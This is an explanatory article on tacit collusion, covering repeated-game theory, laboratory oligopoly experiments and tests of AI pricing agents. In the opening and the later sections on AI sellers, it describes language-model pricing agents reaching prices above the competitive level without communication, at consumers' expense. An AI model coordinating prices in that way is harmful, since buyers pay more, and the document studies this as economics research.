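# Tacit coordination between separately trained AI models: what laboratory oligopoly experiments predict and what tests have found

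## Coordination without communication and how it is measured

Tacit coordination means reaching a jointly profitable outcome without messages or an agreement. Economists have studied it mostly among sellers, and they call it tacit collusion when buyers pay for the result. The question now extends to software that sets prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of a hardware store and its competitor across the street, each with an AI pricing assistant, one running on a model from Google and the other on a model from OpenAI. The owners have never spoken about prices, and the assistants cannot exchange messages. Both shops might still charge $1.90 for weeks for an item that would sell for about $1.47 if each shop set its most profitable price given the other's. What would explain the match, and would it last if either shop cut its price?

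If the two owners had met and settled on $1.90, they would have colluded explicitly. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) adopts the OECD's distinction between explicit collusion, in which firms make direct contact and agree on a price or output, and tacit collusion, in which each firm decides independently, aware that its profit depends on what the others do. Competition law mostly applies to agreements. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, for example, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and two shops that only watch each other's prices have not obviously made one. For that reason, *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) suggested to the European Commission that "tacit coordination" might be the better legal term.

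Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, ran laboratory price markets with and without communication and found that sellers earned higher profits when they could talk, at every market size tested. Evidence about cartels that hold meetings is therefore a poor guide to sellers who don't communicate.

### Quantities, prices and two benchmarks

Two models of competition recur in this research. In quantity competition, or Cournot competition, each seller decides how much to produce, and the market price falls as total output rises. In price competition, or Bertrand competition, each seller sets a price and buyers choose among the sellers.

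In a simple example, two sellers each choose how much to produce at no cost, and the price equals 120 minus their total output. If each produces 40 units, the price is 40 and each earns 1,600. This is the competitive benchmark, and it is a Nash equilibrium of the single round because neither seller can earn more by changing only its own output. In the monopoly benchmark, each produces 30 units, the price rises to 60, and each earns 1,800, the most they can earn together with an equal split. This outcome is hard to sustain because a seller whose rival produces 30 can earn more by producing 45. The price then falls to 45, the seller that deviated earns 2,025, and its rival earns 1,350.

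"Competitive" has a technical sense here and does not imply a low price. In this example, the competitive benchmark price is 40 even though the cost is zero. Price competition between sellers of identical goods drives the price lower. A rival can take every customer from a seller who charges more than cost by charging a cent less, so the competitive price equals cost even with only two sellers. This sudden shift of all customers is awkward to study in experiments, and Georgantzís (2006), in *Testing Oligopoly Theory in the Lab*, reports that experimenters have mostly studied price competition with goods that differ somewhat and quantity competition with identical ones. Comparing the two sets of experiments therefore changes the product as well as the form of competition.

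### What repetition makes possible

In a single round, a seller has no reason to pass up the gain from producing 45. When the same sellers meet repeatedly, taking that gain may lead to lower profits later. The simplest strategy that penalizes deviation in this way is the trigger strategy, in which a seller produces the monopoly share as long as everyone else does and returns permanently to the competitive output after any deviation.

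Whether this holds together depends on patience. Write C for a seller's profit per round while coordination lasts, D for its profit in the one round in which it makes the best possible deviation, and N for its profit at the competitive benchmark. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that the seller puts on profit one round later. Cooperating forever is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which sums to C/(1 − δ). Deviating is worth D now and N in every later round, or D + δN/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

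C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN,

and solving for δ gives the patience threshold

δ* = (D − C) / (D − N).

The numerator is what a seller gains by cheating for one round. The denominator is that gain plus what the seller loses in each later round. In the two-seller example, the threshold is (2,025 − 1,800) / (2,025 − 1,600) = 225/425, or about 0.53.

The general case for linear demand appears in a lecture chapter on implicit cartels, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*. Let A be the price at which demand vanishes, minus the unit cost. With n sellers, each monopoly share earns A²/4n and each competitive output earns A²/(n + 1)². A lone deviator, facing rivals who together produce (n − 1)A/2n, earns (n + 1)²A²/16n². Put these into the formula and A cancels, leaving

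δ* = (n + 1)² / ((n + 1)² + 4n),

which comes to 0.53, 0.57, 0.61 and 0.64 for two, three, four and five sellers. For identical goods sold by price the arithmetic is shorter. A deviator takes the whole monopoly profit instead of one nth of it, and the price war leaves nothing, so the threshold is 1 − 1/n. It starts slightly lower, at 0.50, and climbs much faster, to 0.80 with five sellers. The reason for the climb is the same in both markets. As Ivaldi and colleagues explain, a seller with a smaller share has more customers to steal and less to lose when the arrangement ends.

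None of these thresholds is very hard to meet. If patience reflects only an interest rate R per round, δ equals 1/(1 + R), and a threshold of 0.53 corresponds to interest of 89 per cent between one round and the next. A shop that reprices daily faces far lower interest between rounds, so it would meet the five-seller threshold too. If markets with more sellers turn out to be more competitive, the threshold can therefore hardly be the whole explanation. Ivaldi and colleagues also suggest that larger groups have more trouble reaching a common understanding when nobody can speak, but they concede that economists had written little on this. In a laboratory, δ can also stand for the chance that the market continues for another round, which can be low enough to fall below the threshold.

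The threshold also depends on which punishment the sellers use. The MIT chapter goes on to "carrot and stick" strategies, in which a deviation brings a short, severe price war and then a return to cooperation. In the example, suppose each seller floods the market with 120 units for one round after a deviation, driving the price to zero, and then goes back to 30. A seller who refuses to join in gains nothing, because the rival's output alone has already pushed the price to zero, and the refusal earns another round of the same. Cheating now costs a full round of monopoly profit, and the threshold drops from 0.53 to 0.125. Poor information works in the opposite direction. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, extend the formula to a rival who notices a deviation only with probability ρ:

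δ* = (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N)).

If the rival in the example notices half the time, the threshold rises from 0.53 to 0.69.

Sellers whose discount factor is below the threshold can still sustain a smaller cut in output. If each produces 35 units instead of 30, each earns 1,750 a round, the best deviation earns about 1,806, and a discount factor of 0.27 is enough. Patient sellers can sustain any output between 40 units and 30 each, as well as unequal splits, but competing in every round remains an equilibrium however patient they are. This is an example of the folk theorem, the result that sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of payoffs in a repeated game. Some of these equilibria do not look like coordination. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (Hartline, 2026) discusses one with high prices in which one seller behaves non-competitively while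 the other simply competes.

The theory therefore identifies which outcomes sellers could sustain, but not which one they will reach. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge this gap. It is most of the problem for two sellers who cannot talk, and only experiments can fill it.

### The market in most tests of AI sellers

Much of the experimental work on AI sellers uses a single market, or a close variant of it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set it up for Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error how much profit to expect from each price in each situation. Later researchers put language models in the same seats. Sellers post prices for goods that are similar but not identical, and the share of buyers who choose seller i is

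q_i = exp((a − p_i)/μ) / (Σ_j exp((a − p_j)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)).

Here p_i is the seller's price, a is the quality of its product, a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing (the outside option), and μ measures how different the products are. The usual values are a = 2, a₀ = 0 and μ = 0.25, with a cost of 1 per unit. In this model, which economists call logit demand, each seller has a weight that grows as its price falls, and its share is its weight divided by the sum of all weights, including that of the outside option. With μ at 0.25, a price cut of 0.10 multiplies a seller's weight by about one and a half. Undercutting is therefore quite profitable, but the rival keeps some of its customers.

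The benchmarks have no neat formula, though a few lines of code will find them. The table sets them beside the patience thresholds.

| Sellers | Threshold, quantity competition | Threshold, identical goods sold by price | Threshold, logit market | Competitive price, logit market | Monopoly price, logit market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
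| 4 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 1.31 | 2.10 |

Adding sellers widens the gap between the competitive price and the monopoly price. The competitive price falls because each seller has more rivals to lose customers to. The monopoly price rises because fewer buyers choose to buy nothing when they have more products to choose from. Monopoly profit is about 1.5 times competitive profit with two sellers and about 2.5 times with four, so sellers gain more from coordinating. The temptation to undercut also grows. Lee calculates that in the four-seller market, a seller who drops to 1.50 while the others stay at the monopoly price earns 0.34 a round instead of 0.20, and each rival earns only 0.08. Calvano and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.95, far above every threshold in the logit column, so their programs could in principle have sustained the monopoly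 price with any of these numbers of sellers.

To compare markets of different sizes, researchers place each result on a scale between the two benchmarks. The collusion index is

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

so that 0 means competitive profit and 1 means full monopoly profit. The price index is the same ratio computed on prices. The names are not uniform in the literature. Calvano and colleagues call the profit ratio the "average profit gain", while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, give the name "collusion index" to the ratio of prices. This matters when one reads the numbers side by side, because profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price. Two sellers who both charge 1.70, halfway between the benchmarks, have a price index of 0.5 and a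 collusion index of 0.71.

Keppo and colleagues use another measure, the percentage by which the price exceeds the competitive price. In the two-seller market, the monopoly price is only 31 per cent above the competitive price, so a 20 per cent increase covers about two thirds of the gap between them.

A small positive profit index may not indicate coordination. Q-learning programs must pick from a list of allowed prices, which may not include the exact competitive price. Calvano and colleagues note that sellers who merely round up to the next allowed price already have a profit index close to 0.12.

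Low values of the collusion index can mislead more seriously. Profit falls when sellers undercut each other, but also when they charge so much that buyers give up. If four sellers all post 3.00, about 93 per cent of buyers buy nothing, each seller earns less than half the competitive profit, and the collusion index is −0.40. The index is also −0.40 if all four post 1.14. The price index separates the two cases, since it is 2.3 in the expensive market and negative in the cheap one. In Lee's tests, markets made up entirely of OpenAI's GPT-5 nano averaged a collusion index of −0.15, which on its own would suggest fierce competition, but their mean price was 2.62, well above the monopoly price.

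### Four routes to the same high price

Neither index shows why a price is high. Two shops can arrive at $1.90 for different reasons, and what would happen next depends on those reasons.

Many economists use the word collusion only for schemes of reward and punishment, such as the trigger strategy. Each seller keeps its price high because it expects a cut to provoke a response that costs it more than the cut earns. Calvano and colleagues insist that high prices alone do not prove this, since sellers who have failed to find their best strategy may also charge too much. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso say collusion requires a path of prices that sellers keep to, a response that makes departing from it unprofitable, and a reason for the punisher to carry out that response. A rival's price that dips after an undercut and then recovers is consistent with such a scheme but does not establish it, because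 the undercutting seller may still have gained overall. Researchers disagree about whether the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues meet the full definition.

A focal point is an option that stands out, such as a round number or the price everyone charged last year. A seller may choose such a price because it expects others to notice it too. This helps explain how sellers settle on one of the many outcomes the folk theorem allows. A focal point can explain how sellers reach a price but not why they keep it, because once both shops charge $2.00, each still gains by cutting to $1.95 unless something else deters it. To study only how people reach the same choice, researchers use games in which two strangers just have to name the same option and neither has any reason to undercut.

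Learning rules can raise prices without threats or a prominent number. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Through Trial and Error to Collusion*, analyse sellers who know nothing about demand and follow one rule: keep changing output in the same direction while profit rises, and reverse when it falls. They prove that in a quantity market this process ends at the joint-profit maximum. In the two-seller example, if both start at 40 units and cut output by one, the price rises to 42 and each seller's profit rises from 1,600 to 1,638, so both keep cutting until they reach 30. While they move together, neither finds out what it would earn by changing output alone. At 29, profit falls to 1,798 and both reverse.

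Something similar can happen with ordinary pricing software. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that programs that estimate demand and then charge the price that looks best on that estimate can reach high prices without learned threats. If a program leaves competitors out of the estimate, it may underestimate how sensitive buyers are to price, because it loses few customers when rivals' prices happen to rise along with its own.

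Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that Q-learning sellers can, with positive probability, lock in a high price because they never tried undercutting while they were still experimenting. They prove the same for the competitive price, and chance events during experimentation determine which of the two the sellers reach. Imitation, another simple rule, can either support high prices or undermine them. A seller who immediately matches any price cut removes rivals' incentive to cut, but a seller in a quantity market who copies the highest earner copies whoever produced most, which raises output.

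The last possibility is that the two sellers charge matching high prices because they have similar habits, without paying attention to each other. Chica and colleagues call this strategy naive collusion and show that it is generally not an equilibrium. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains that a firm that charges a high price unconditionally is easily exploited by one that undercuts it. In Lee's data, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened at exactly 3.00 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 at exactly 2.50 in every one of their 220 appearances each. The models had not yet seen a rival's price, so they could not have been responding to one. The openings alone do not show whether the cause was a habit or a focal point that each model expected others to share.

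Keppo and colleagues argue that elevated prices harm consumers whatever process produces them, and that for language models the outcome is the only thing anyone can currently measure with confidence. Calvano and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They reason that firms would soon discard programs that grossly fail to optimise, and that such programs are unlikely to concern a competition authority. The first argument holds for what customers pay now, which is the same under all four routes, and the second holds for predicting later prices, which depend on the route. If rivals punish a price cut, the seller who made it ends up worse off and the old price returns. If the rival is following a fixed habit, the cut brings in customers for as long as the habit lasts. Real markets may also combine routes, with a focal point setting the price and fear of retaliation keeping it there.

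### What separately trained models still share

Separately trained models are less independent than the term suggests. Different developers train their models on text that overlaps to an unknown degree, and Keppo and colleagues point out that this text includes textbook treatments of competition and oligopoly. Two models may both draw on the same textbook when setting prices, without any instruction to do so, much as two managers might draw on a course they both took.

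Training methods overlap as well. OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek all train a model first on a large body of general text and then on narrower tasks. Sometimes models from different developers are also built from the same earlier model. Keppo and colleagues ran most of their tests on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by transferring the reasoning of its own model into Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If it competed in a market against an ordinary Qwen model, the two sellers would carry different developers' names even though they had started from the same weights.

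The models also have the experimenter's instructions in common. Lee gave all four developers' models the same message, which stated the cost and instructed them to maximise cumulative profit over the long run and set a price between 0.00 and 5.00. Claude always opened at 2.50, the midpoint of that range, so the number may have come from the message as much as from the model. If two shops bought their assistants from different vendors, the assistants would probably not have the same instructions.

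## How many sellers: laboratory markets from two firms upward

In laboratory markets with five sellers, people seldom sustain the monopoly price, although in theory five patient sellers can do so as well as two can. Economists have tried since the early 1960s to find how many sellers it takes for this coordination to fail.

The standard method comes from Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel, whose experiments appeared in 1963. *Tacit Collusion* (Engel, 2015) describes their procedure. Fouraker and Siegel led 291 students one at a time to separate cubicles and assigned them at random to groups of two or three. The students never learned who their rivals were and could influence them only through their choices in the market. An assistant stood in for the buyers and followed a fixed demand schedule. Each student had a table showing how profit depended on the group's choices. Some groups chose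 prices and others quantities, and some sellers also saw what each rival earned. Later experimenters replaced the assistant with a computer but kept most of the design.

Horstmann (2016), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries*, placed these old results on the scale between the competitive and monopoly benchmarks. In the price markets where sellers had full information, the index was 0.41 with two sellers and 0.04 with three. In the matching quantity markets, it was about −0.25 with either two or three sellers, because people produced more than the competitive output. Adding a third seller therefore eliminated nearly all collusion in the price markets but made little difference in the quantity markets, which showed no collusion even with two sellers.

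### From two sellers to five

In *Two are few and four are many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), whose trial-and-error rule was described earlier, reviewed the existing quantity experiments, which differed in many details, and then ran markets with two, three, four and five sellers in a single framework. The goods were identical, and the price fell in a straight line as total output rose. Players knew the demand and their costs, or could look them up, and stayed in the same group for 25 rounds. There were six markets with two sellers, eight with three, six with four and six with five, with 90 players in total. Sellers in larger markets earn less each, so the experimenters converted profits into cash at a different rate for each market size.

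The table translates their results, as Horstmann recalculated them, into the earlier example, in which production is free and the price equals 120 minus total output. The monopoly output and price are both 60, however many sellers there are.

| Sellers | Competitive total output | Output people chose | Competitive price | Price people reached | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 72 | 40 | 48 | 0.60 |
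| 3 | 90 | 89 | 30 | 31 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 96 | 94 | 24 | 26 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 100 | 104 | 20 | 16 | −0.27 |

Two sellers produced about a tenth less than the competitive output, which was enough to capture 60 per cent of the extra profit available. Three sellers produced almost exactly the competitive output, four came close to it, and five exceeded it. The paper's title became a slogan in the field, but it leaves out markets with three sellers, and the data support few conclusions about them. The gap between two sellers and three is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02), but three and four are indistinguishable, and the four-seller average is the higher one. With six or eight markets of each size, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

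### What the pooled experiments add

Engel collected 657 experimental treatments from 140 papers. On average, sellers reached 56 per cent of full collusion in markets of two, 44 per cent in markets of three and 30 per cent in markets of four. The averages for larger markets are erratic, at 44 per cent for five sellers and 37 per cent for six, because large markets are expensive to run and researchers have tested few of them. Only five of the 657 treatments had seven sellers. The number of sellers explains only about 11 per cent of the variation between treatments. When Engel allowed for possible similarities between treatments from the same paper, the drop from two sellers to four remained statistically significant, but the drop from two to three did not.

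These percentages look far higher than the indices above, mainly because Engel's scale starts at a different point. Its zero is the Walrasian equilibrium, the output at which price equals cost. In one of Fouraker and Siegel's three-seller markets, the sellers produced 48.1 units in total, where the monopoly output was 30, the competitive benchmark 45 and the Walrasian output 60. That is 40 per cent collusion on Engel's scale, but measured from the competitive benchmark the index is −0.21, which makes the sellers look slightly more aggressive than the benchmark.

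Engel measures from cost because buyers pay more than cost even at the competitive benchmark, which matters to an authority deciding on a merger. But adding a seller can lower the score in two ways, by weakening coordination and by lowering the benchmark price itself. In a quantity market with identical goods, linear demand and constant costs, sellers who play the competitive benchmark in every round score 67 per cent on Engel's scale when there are two of them, 50 per cent when there are three and 40 per cent when there are four. Part of the decline in the pooled data would therefore appear even if nobody ever coordinated.

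Horstmann pooled a smaller set, the nine studies that each varied the number of sellers, and measured outcomes relative to the competitive benchmark. Markets with two sellers scored 0.26 higher than markets with three on the price index and 0.35 higher on the collusion index. The difference between three and four sellers was about 0.02 on either index and was not statistically significant.

Horstmann's thesis concluded that the fourth seller doesn't matter, but the earlier studies could hardly have shown that it does. Only three of them had run both three-seller and four-seller markets. Horstmann compared the sizes within each study using a signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences consistently point one way. With three pairs, the exact one-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.125, even if all three differences point the same way. The collusion index with three sellers was also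 only 0.00 to 0.07 in those studies, so a fourth seller had almost no collusion to remove.

The effect of the number of sellers is better studied in markets where three sellers still collude. Horstmann ran such markets with 212 students in Karlsruhe, in groups of two, three or four that stayed together for 60 rounds. The goods were close but imperfect substitutes. Sellers chose prices in half of the treatments and quantities in the other half. Each treatment had a single group size and 12 markets (11 in one case). After every round, players saw each rival's price, quantity and profit. They chose from a scale of 0 to 100, with the monopoly choice always at 50 so that it was equally easy to find at every group size. Another 84 students played price markets of three or four sellers in which one had a better product, which gave it 50 per cent more profit than a rival at the competitive benchmark.

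| Sellers | Price markets, equal sellers | Quantity markets, equal sellers | Price markets, one stronger seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.44 | not run |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The entries are average collusion indices, which fall in every column as the number of sellers rises. But Horstmann found no statistically significant difference between three sellers and four. The estimated drop was 0.08 for equal sellers (standard error 0.12) and 0.10 for unequal sellers (standard error 0.11). Two years later, *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) reported 368 participants, 72 more than the thesis, and found that collusion did fall strictly from two to three to four sellers. This held for equal and unequal sellers, whether they competed on price or quantity.

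The averages were already consistent with this, but the thesis had too few markets to confirm it. Price markets of the same size varied with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so an experimenter would need about 35 markets of each size for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop of 0.2. The quantity markets varied more than twice as much. In a two-seller quantity market, monopoly profit was only 7 per cent above competitive profit, so a small loss of profit changed the index a lot. One unusually aggressive pair ended almost three standard deviations below the average.

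Having one stronger seller in the market lowered the collusion index about as much as adding a third seller did. The drop was 0.29 in markets of three and 0.22 in markets of four, compared with 0.26 when going from two equal sellers to three. Engel's pooled data show no effect of inequality between sellers, so this result needs support from other laboratories.

Horstmann's profit levels are also a reason not to read too much into the slogan. Four equal sellers who chose prices kept 39 per cent of the extra profit, compared with 7 per cent for Huck and colleagues' four-seller groups. Horstmann's markets lasted longer, the goods were not identical, and the monopoly choice was at the exact middle of the scale, where people tend to look first. Any of these could help explain the gap. Time is perhaps the most obvious explanation, and experimenters have since run four-seller markets for 1,200 rounds.

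### Is it the number, or what changes with the number?

Adding sellers to a market increases the number of people who must coordinate and changes each seller's incentive to collude. In *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021) tried to separate these effects by varying the number of sellers while holding the incentive fixed.

They summarise the bargain with the Friedman index, which is what a seller gains each round by cooperating instead of competing, divided by what it gains by cheating on rivals who cooperate. In the earlier notation, the index is (C − N)/(D − C). The patience threshold is 1/(1 + index), so a lower index raises the threshold and makes cooperation harder to sustain.

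In an ordinary quantity market, the ratio falls as sellers join. Hanaki and Masiliūnas scaled profits so that every seller earned 386 points a round at the competitive benchmark. With two sellers, cooperation added 32 points, and cheating on a cooperating rival added a further 36. With four, the figures were 144 and 225. The ratio dropped from 0.89 to 0.64 because the gain from cheating grew faster than the gain from cooperating.

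To hold the ratio still, they changed how strongly rivals' output affects a seller's price. Each seller's price was

p_i = 81 − q_i − θ × (total output of the rivals),

with a cost of 1 per unit. In an ordinary market with identical goods, θ is 1. In the adjusted markets, Hanaki and Masiliūnas set it to 3 with two sellers, 1.5 with three and 1 with four. If every rival produces 10 units, a seller's price then falls by 30 whether it has one rival or three. The monopoly output is 10 at every size, the competitive output is 16, and the profits at both points are the same too.

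These markets ran for 20 rounds with 360 participants at the Université Côte d'Azur. The table's second-to-last column gives average output divided by competitive output, so a value above 1 means that sellers produced more than the competitive amount. The last column gives average profit.

| Market | θ | Monopoly output per seller | Competitive output per seller | Friedman index | Output ratio | Profit |
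|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2 sellers | 1 | 20 | 26.7 | 0.89 | 1.02 | 340 |
| Ordinary, 4 sellers | 1 | 10 | 16 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 230 |
| Adjusted, 2 sellers | 3 | 10 | 16 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 387 |
| Adjusted, 3 sellers | 1.5 | 10 | 16 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 371 |
| Adjusted, 4 sellers | 1 | 10 | 16 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 372 |

The usual effect was large in the ordinary markets and absent in the adjusted ones. Hanaki and Masiliūnas conclude that the number of sellers has no direct effect on average output or profit, and that the effect in earlier experiments came from changes in incentives or in which choices stand out.

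The two rows for four sellers suggest that the second of these accounted for much of the effect. Both rows describe the same market, with the same demand, costs and Friedman index, and differ only in how the choices were presented. In the ordinary version, players could produce anything from 0 to 50 units. In the adjusted version, the range was 8 to 24, and the screen showed it as a scale from 0 to 16. This change alone lowered output from 30 per cent above the competitive level to exactly that level.

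Confusion alone can produce a number effect when sellers choose from the same range of outputs in every market. A seller who picks at random between 0 and 50 produces 25 units on average. With two sellers, that is slightly below the competitive output of 26.7 and looks mildly collusive. With four sellers, the competitive output is 16, so the same random picks look very competitive. Hanaki and Masiliūnas make the point more carefully with quantal response equilibrium, a model in which players choose better options more often than worse ones but still make mistakes. At a realistic rate of mistakes, the model predicts an average output of 26.8 with two sellers and 20.6 with four.

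The same arithmetic makes the results from the adjusted markets less conclusive than they look. Choices there could range from 8 to 24, and the midpoint is 16, the competitive output, so random players would average 16 however many sellers there were and show no number effect. With two sellers, choices had a standard deviation of 4.9, which is what random picks from that range would give. It fell to 4.2 with three sellers and 3.7 with four. Individual choices were closer to the monopoly output than to the competitive one in 5.8 of 20 rounds with two sellers and in 3.0 with four. Random picks would be closer to the monopoly output in about 5.9 rounds, so the higher figure for two sellers is not clear evidence of more collusion in small markets. A mixture of pairs that cooperate and pairs that fight would produce a similar spread, so random choice is only one possible explanation.

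The numbers used to label output choices also affected prices. In the adjusted markets, higher numbers on the screen meant more output for half of the players and less output for the other half. People tend to pick 10, which stood for 18 units on the normal scale, slightly more than the competitive output, and 14 on the reversed scale, slightly less. Reversing the scale raised the price index by 0.24, although no economic theory predicts that numbering should matter. Doubling the number of sellers from two to four lowered the index by only 0.05, a difference that could easily be chance.

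Other experiments give mixed support to the explanation by incentives. In 1968 Dolbear and colleagues ran price markets with two and four sellers and a Friedman index of 1.25 at both sizes. Horstmann calculated a price index of 0.30 for the 18 markets with two sellers and −0.04 for the 9 markets with four. The difference was starker in Horstmann's own experiment, where two sellers choosing prices had a collusion index of 0.81 and four sellers choosing quantities had one of 0.20, although both groups faced a Friedman index of 0.75. Because those markets also differ in what the sellers choose, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of sellers, but it does show that the Friedman index by itself predicts little. Across the nine pooled studies, its correlation with the collusion index was practically zero.

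The adjusted two-seller market is also somewhat artificial. With θ at 3, an extra unit from the rival lowers a seller's price three times as much as an extra unit of the seller's own, which doesn't happen with any ordinary product. Hanaki and Masiliūnas show that the effect of the number of sellers on average output can disappear when incentives and labels are held constant, but in real markets they change as sellers are added. A shop that gains two more competitors is more tempted to undercut and, at the same time, finds it harder to coordinate.

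### The same markets with talk

Letting sellers talk should help large groups more than small ones if large groups fail to coordinate because they cannot find a common plan, but it should help them less if they fail because cheating is too profitable. Fonseca and Normann's experiment provides evidence on this, because they ran the same price markets with and without communication.

Their market has 300 buyers, each of whom wants one unit and will pay up to 100 for it. Production costs nothing. Two, four, six or eight sellers each name a whole number from 0 to 100 as their price. The seller with the lowest price serves all the buyers, and sellers who tie for the lowest price share them. The competitive price is practically zero and the monopoly price is 100, so the selling price divided by 100 is both the price index and the collusion index. The same sellers stayed together for 29 rounds without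 communication and then, with no advance warning, for 24 rounds with it. Before each of those later rounds, they had one minute to type messages to the whole group, and they could write almost anything but could not reveal who they were.

There were six groups of each size, and the averages below leave out the first five rounds.

| Sellers | Selling price without talk | Selling price with talk | Gain from talk |
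|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43.2 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54.1 |

Prices fall as the number of sellers rises, whether or not the sellers can talk. Without talk, prices drop sharply between two sellers and four, while with talk they decline more gradually, and eight sellers who talk do slightly better than two who don't. Talking helps most with four sellers. Two sellers have less to gain because they already earn half of the monopoly profit without it. Eight sellers could gain almost all of that profit, but they can't keep their agreements. When all members of a group charged 100, the arrangement lasted 16 rounds on average with four sellers and fewer than four rounds with eight.

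With only six groups of each size, the peak at four sellers is less certain than the other results. The difference in gain between four sellers and two has a p-value of 0.055, and the gains with six and eight sellers do not differ significantly from the gain with two. Talk clearly raised prices, since they rose in all 24 groups.

Fonseca and Normann also reversed the order for six further groups of four, which talked first and then lost the ability to. Their average price in the silent phase was 67. Groups of four that played both phases in silence averaged 3 and then 6, so practice alone does not explain the high price. Four sellers can therefore keep a high price without talking, at least for 24 rounds, if something has first brought them to it. From the twenty-first round of each phase, the chance of another round was 5/6, above the 0.75 needed to make a high price worth keeping for four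 sellers of identical goods. The groups that never talked thus had enough incentive to keep a high price but lacked a way to reach one.

The temptation to undercut does not seem to explain everything, because it was the same before and after a conversation, yet the price was ten times higher afterwards. Talking helped less when there were eight sellers. They could discuss the price before every round, but once it had fallen below 99, it was back at 100 in the next round only about one time in a hundred.

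The experiment also shows why it matters which price one reports. When sellers could not talk to each other, the average price they posted was 54 with two sellers, 18 with four, 23 with six and 29 with eight. The average rose from four sellers to eight because larger groups more often included someone asking for a high price, presumably as a signal to the others. But buyers paid only the lowest price, which kept falling as the number of sellers grew.

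### A prediction for AI sellers

Most tests of AI sellers use the logit market, so the nearest human evidence comes from Horstmann's price markets with equal sellers rather than the quantity markets behind the slogan "two are few and four are many". Horstmann's price index was 0.83 with two sellers, 0.61 with three and 0.43 with four. In the logit market, those values would correspond to prices of about 1.84, 1.75 and 1.64. The incentive to coordinate also weakens as sellers are added, with the Friedman index in the logit market falling from about 1.5 with two sellers to 0.8 with four.

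The exact levels are a rough guide because they depend on labels and on how long the market lasts, but the direction of the effect is more certain. If separately trained models respond to the number of rivals as people do, then with the same instructions, the same range of prices and no messages, their average price should be above the competitive benchmark with two sellers and fall when a third and a fourth join.

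The prediction has to hold for the price itself as well as for the index. Because the benchmarks change when sellers join, a model that ignores its rivals can appear to respond to their number. If each seller picks a price at random between 0.00 and 5.00, the range in Lee's instructions, the average price is 2.50 regardless of the number of sellers, but the price index drops from 2.3 with two sellers to 1.6 with four. If each seller always charges 1.70, however, the index stays at about 0.5 with two to five sellers.

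If AI sellers vary from run to run as much as Horstmann's groups did, about nine runs of each size would be enough to detect the expected difference of 0.4 between two sellers and four. Separating three from four would take about 35. The prediction fails if four sellers charge as much as two with enough runs to detect the difference, and the laboratory's most dependable result about people would then not apply to these sellers. This could happen because silent groups of four people charged high prices after an earlier conversation had led them to do so, and models that have learned from the same textbooks may start with high prices.

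## Unequal sellers in the laboratory

The obvious way for equal sellers to share the gains from coordination is to charge the same price and split the market equally. Real competitors usually differ in cost, capacity or product. A seller with lower costs wants a lower price than its rival does and has little reason to accept half of the market. If it gets much more than half, the rival has less to lose by cheating.

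### An example with unequal costs

In the two-seller quantity market from earlier, the price equals 120 minus total output. If one seller now has a cost of 15 per unit while the other still has no costs, the low-cost seller produces 45 units at the competitive benchmark and the high-cost seller produces 30. The price is 45, and the low-cost seller earns 2,025 while the high-cost seller earns 900.

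Their joint profit is highest, at 3,600, when the low-cost seller produces 60 units and the high-cost seller shuts down. Sellers who cannot pay each other are unlikely to reach that outcome. If both stay in the market with fixed shares of total output, the low-cost seller's profit is highest at a price of 60 and the high-cost seller's at 67.50.

If the sellers settle on 60, they still have to divide 60 units of output between them. The table shows four ways to do this. "Gain from cheating" is the extra profit from the best one-round deviation, and the last two columns give each seller's patience threshold.

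| Output, low-cost / high-cost | Profit, low-cost | Profit, high-cost | Gain from cheating, low-cost | Gain from cheating, high-cost | Threshold, low-cost | Threshold, high-cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 30 | 1,800 | 1,350 | 225 | 56 | never | 0.11 |
| 36 / 24 | 2,160 | 1,080 | 144 | 110 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 38 / 22 | 2,280 | 990 | 121 | 132 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 40 / 20 | 2,400 | 900 | 100 | 156 | 0.21 | never |

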